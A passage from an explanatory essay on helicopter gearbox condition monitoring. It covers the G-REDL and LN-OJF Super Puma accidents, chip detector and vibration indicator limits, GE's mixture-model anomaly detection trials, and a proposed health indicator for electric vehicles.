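| Date | Recorded warnings from the planet-stage chip detector | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 24 March | 667 | The ground computer displayed none of them, because the data card had not closed down properly, perhaps because it was full |
| 25 March | 76, then 94 | Engineers found one particle, 2.88 by 0.8 mm, and returned the helicopter to service |
| 26 to 31 March | none | Engineers inspected the detectors at every turnaround in Aberdeen and found nothing |
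| 1 April | 4 in under two minutes | The system stored them without alerting the pilots, and the gearbox failed about a minute later |

The investigators could not explain why one particle caused so many warnings, but the decision on 25 March mattered more. The engineer who found the particle did not think it unusual, because particles had turned up on other helicopters after rotor-head replacements like the one G-REDL had just had. The engineers phoned the manufacturer because they were also investigating an odd vibration trend in a different gear. The manufacturer's specialist understood that the metal came from the main part of the gearbox, not the planet stages. The manufacturer later traced the vibration trend to an error in the ground software, so the engineers had been dealing with a false alarm and a real one at the same time.

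The maintenance manual required engineers to open the planet-stage module if they found a particle on its detector. They instead used a general task card that had no pictures of typical particles, and concluded that the particle was a flake of silver or cadmium plating, which the card listed as unimportant. They then cancelled a planned gearbox replacement. Laboratory examination after the accident showed that the particle came from the outer race of the gear that failed.

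A piece of bearing steel is about as readable as a condition indicator can be, but people still misread it. Participants in the apartment experiment also overlooked errors in a readable model, although in this case the causes were a misleading precedent and confusion during a phone call.

The vibration indicators showed no relevant trend. The manufacturer later calculated additional indicators from the raw signals, and two of them had risen during the final weeks. Its specialists said that even these would not have led them to recommend any maintenance. The system measured the second-stage bearings only every 45 minutes. The last measurement came 35 minutes before the cockpit microphone recorded the first sound consistent with damage, so the data cannot show whether the indicators would have responded at the very end.

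### LN-OJF, 2016: a crack that shed too little metal

On 29 April 2016 the main rotor came off LN-OJF, an EC 225 Super Puma, near Turøy in Norway, killing all 13 people on board. Its planet gears had the same design as G-REDL's but carried 12 to 14% more load. Divers recovered the piece of gear where the crack began, which was missing in the G-REDL case, so investigators could follow the crack from its origin. The Accident Investigation Board Norway's *Report on the air accident near Turøy, Øygarden municipality, Hordaland county, Norway* (2018) traces the crack to a microscopic pit in the outer race. Such cracks usually turn back to the surface and release flakes of steel, but this one mostly continued beneath the surface, then turned towards the gear teeth and split the gear.

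Some of the weaknesses exposed in 2009 had been fixed. The manufacturer had removed a ring of magnets that had probably kept debris away from the detectors, and the planet-stage detector on LN-OJF could trigger a cockpit warning, but no warning came. Engineers had inspected the detectors six times in the gearbox's last 260 flight hours, most recently about 15 hours before the accident, and found no metal. The manufacturer analysed more than 150 hours of vibration data and found no abnormal trend, and the gearbox had vibrated less than the fleet average.

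The detectors were unlikely to help. Before the final break-up, the damaged race had released about 28 mm² of its surface. The maintenance rules called for removing the gearbox once engineers had collected 50 mm² of debris, or a single large particle. In a bench test that the manufacturer began after the G-REDL accident, the detectors caught 12% of the particles. At that rate they would have caught about 3 mm² of the 28, and the race would have had to lose more than 400 mm² before they collected 50. These figures are approximate because the 12% is a share of the number of particles, not of their area. The bench also lacked the standard oil cooler, which trapped some of the largest particles on the real helicopter. Nobody knew the cooler trapped them until investigators opened the one from the wreck.

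The designers had assumed that a damaged race would shed plenty of metal long before the gear broke. The Norwegian investigators describe "a failure mode which was not previously anticipated or assessed". That is true of the certification, but in 2011 Jarvis and Sleight had already pointed out that the recovered parts of G-REDL's gear did not fit the usual pattern of spalling, and had raised the possibility of a crack that started at a material defect and stayed undetectable until it reached the surface. The manufacturer regarded the G-REDL accident mainly as a maintenance error and concentrated on improving the detection of debris. The bench test was long delayed, and nobody analysed its results until 2016.

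Certification rules for large helicopters required chip detectors but did not specify how much debris they had to catch. For battery monitors in cars, by contrast, authorities check the readings and leave the method to the manufacturer. The Accident Investigation Board Norway recommended adding a performance requirement for chip detectors. It also recommended designing gearboxes so that no internal failure can cause a catastrophe, since an adequate warning system might not be possible.

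### What the detectors caught

The Norwegian report also lists nine cases of outer-race spalling in this family of helicopters between 2001 and 2016. Chip detectors led to the discovery of six, an overhaul workshop found the seventh, and the other two are the accidents. If G-REDL's particle counts as a detection, the detectors responded in seven of the nine cases. If the nine were a random sample, the true miss rate could be as high as 55% at 95% confidence.

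The sample is not random, however, and it probably makes the detectors look better than they are, because engineers learned of most cases when a detector caught something. As far as the investigators could establish, the manufacturer did not cut open any of the second-stage planet gears that workshops scrapped at overhaul between the two accidents, so nobody knows how many had hidden cracks.

One of the six successes is especially similar to the LN-OJF case. In 2011, engineers removed the gearbox of another Super Puma, G-REDN, after a routine inspection found three particles on a detector. Its planet gear had also lost 28 mm² of its race, and again no electronic warning had appeared. The same amount of damage led to a repair on one helicopter and went unnoticed on the other, which suggests that chance played a large part.

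Between the G-REDL accident and August 2010, a review of every case of outer-race spalling in planet bearings on that helicopter type found that none had changed the vibration signature. Vibration monitoring works well on the bearings of the tail rotor drive shaft, where the accelerometers are close by.

These records support the idea that engineers can fully understand an indicator that still misses a particular failure, but the two indicators failed for different reasons. Engineers knew that vibration was a poor guide to planet bearings and relied on debris instead, but they had not allowed for a crack that produced little debris. A more transparent formula would not have helped in either case. A black-box model might have found a pattern that the engineers' indicators missed, but only if the damage had affected the signal from a distant sensor. Research at Cranfield University suggests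 that sensors inside the gearbox would detect such damage better, though the research used limited data and hardware unsuitable for service.

### A learned layer over readable indicators

The UK regulator tried machine learning because vibration alert limits had missed a large crack in a helicopter gearbox. In 2002, engineers removed the gearbox from a Super Puma after a chip warning and found a badly cracked bevel pinion, a gear in the main drive. The warning came only because a secondary crack happened to release a fragment. Several vibration indicators had shown trends, but none had triggered an alert.

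The regulator commissioned GE Aviation to develop a better method with the operator Bristow Helicopters. The fleet initially consisted of 15 Super Pumas of the older AS332L type. GE built separate models for 35 shaft and gear analyses, using existing indicators, such as the strength of a gear's meshing frequency, instead of feeding raw vibration into a network.

Supervised learning was not practical because faults are rare and one type of fault can look different each time. GE therefore modelled normal behaviour with a Gaussian mixture, which describes the density of normal readings as a sum of bell-shaped clusters:

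$$p(x) = \sum_{k} w_k\, \mathcal{N}(x;\, \mu_k, \Sigma_k).$$

Here $x$ is the set of indicator values for one component, and cluster $k$ has weight $w_k$, centre $\mu_k$ and spread $\Sigma_k$. If $p(x)$ is very low, the reading is unlike anything normal.

A model that combines several indicators can detect unusual readings that separate limits miss. Suppose two indicators have a correlation of 0.9, and each has an alert limit of three standard deviations. A reading with both indicators two standard deviations above average is ordinary, but a reading with one two above and the other two below is very unusual, even though neither reaches its limit. When distance is adjusted for the correlation, the first reading is 2.1 standard deviations from the centre and the second is 8.9.

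The historical data included records from undetected faults and bad sensors, which a model fitted to all the data would learn to treat as normal. GE removed clusters that did not appear to represent normal behaviour. It also built two models for each component, one to detect unusual values and one to detect unusual trends, because every gearbox has its own normal level.

Bristow tested the system in service from May to November 2006. GE then added a probability of anomaly between 0 and 1, so that one alert limit could serve every component. It also added "influence factors", which show how much each indicator contributed to an alert. A second trial ran from January to June 2008 and continued informally until December.

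According to the UK Civil Aviation Authority, the trials revealed mechanical defects and faulty instruments that are harder to find with ordinary limits, and reduced the rate of false alerts. These results are encouraging evidence for a learned model with readable inputs. An engineer who receives an alert can look up the indicators behind it and inspect the named gear, even if the mixture model is hard to follow.

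The evidence has a serious gap, though. Jarvis and Sleight quote GE's admission that during the two trials it could not obtain any workshop reports on gearboxes that operators had removed because of unusual vibration or metal debris. Without such a report, nobody can tell whether an alert came from a worn gear or a healthy one. GE also developed the method and analysed the second trial's alerts itself. The cracked pinion that prompted the project was a useful demonstration, but the developers already knew about the crack.

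Jarvis and Sleight's team then commissioned GE to apply the method to G-REDL's data. The analysis showed no anomaly related to the failed gear, whose readings were well within the normal range for the fleet. Some of the bearing indicators were invalid, so this was not a clean test, but a learned layer can only use what its inputs contain. In December 2011 the regulator wrote that systems of this kind would raise gearbox monitoring to a satisfactory level, but the G-REDL result was already a reason to exclude planet bearings from that judgement.

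### A condition indicator for electric cars

Puttero, Verna and colleagues (2026) at the Politecnico di Torino propose a similar approach for cars in *A Data-Driven Health Indicator for Condition Monitoring of Electric Vehicles*. They start from the problem GE had, that reliable records of faults, repairs and remaining life are often missing. Their vehicle condition indicator uses telemetry, the measurements a car records while driving.

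The method first compresses the many signals into a few combinations and groups them into typical operating conditions. This is meant to keep a change in use, such as a move from city streets to motorways, from looking like wear. It then measures how rare new data are and how far they lie from the normal groups. A persistent deviation may indicate wear, while a brief one is more likely a passing disturbance. The result is a relative measure of condition and does not estimate remaining life.

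Puttero and colleagues split their score by subsystem, such as the battery, the power electronics and the brakes, so that it is not a black box. A workshop would then know where to start looking. This is less specific than a bearing's fault frequency, because a high score for the power electronics means only that their behaviour has changed. The cause might be failing solder, a drifting sensor or a software update.

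In a case study on real telemetry, the indicator changed before the car's records showed an explicit fault. To judge how useful that is, an operator would need to know how often the indicator also changed in cars that stayed healthy. Suppose 20 cars in a fleet of 10,000 are developing a fault and the indicator flags 200 cars. If the flagged cars include 18 of the 20, the indicator is a good screening tool. If it flagged cars at random, they would include 0.4 of the 20 on average. Without failure records, the operator couldn't tell these two cases apart, because both produce 200 flagged cars.

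Without labels, researchers can still check whether the score stays stable when the weather or the driver changes, and whether it rises when they add an artificial fault to the data. They cannot measure the miss rate, the false-alarm rate or the warning time, or confirm that the model identified the right subsystem. Comparing batteries across a fleet can also miss ageing, because a worn battery looks normal if the others have lost capacity at the same rate.

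Failure records like those in the Scania study let researchers count both detected failures and false alarms. A carmaker could collect similar evidence for the Torino indicator by having workshops report what they find in flagged cars. These reports would identify false alarms, but to find missed faults the carmaker would also have to inspect a random sample of unflagged cars. The helicopter industry lacked both kinds of evidence for planet gears. Carmakers have a better chance of collecting them, because there are far more cars than helicopters and a workshop can examine a worn part without waiting for an accident.
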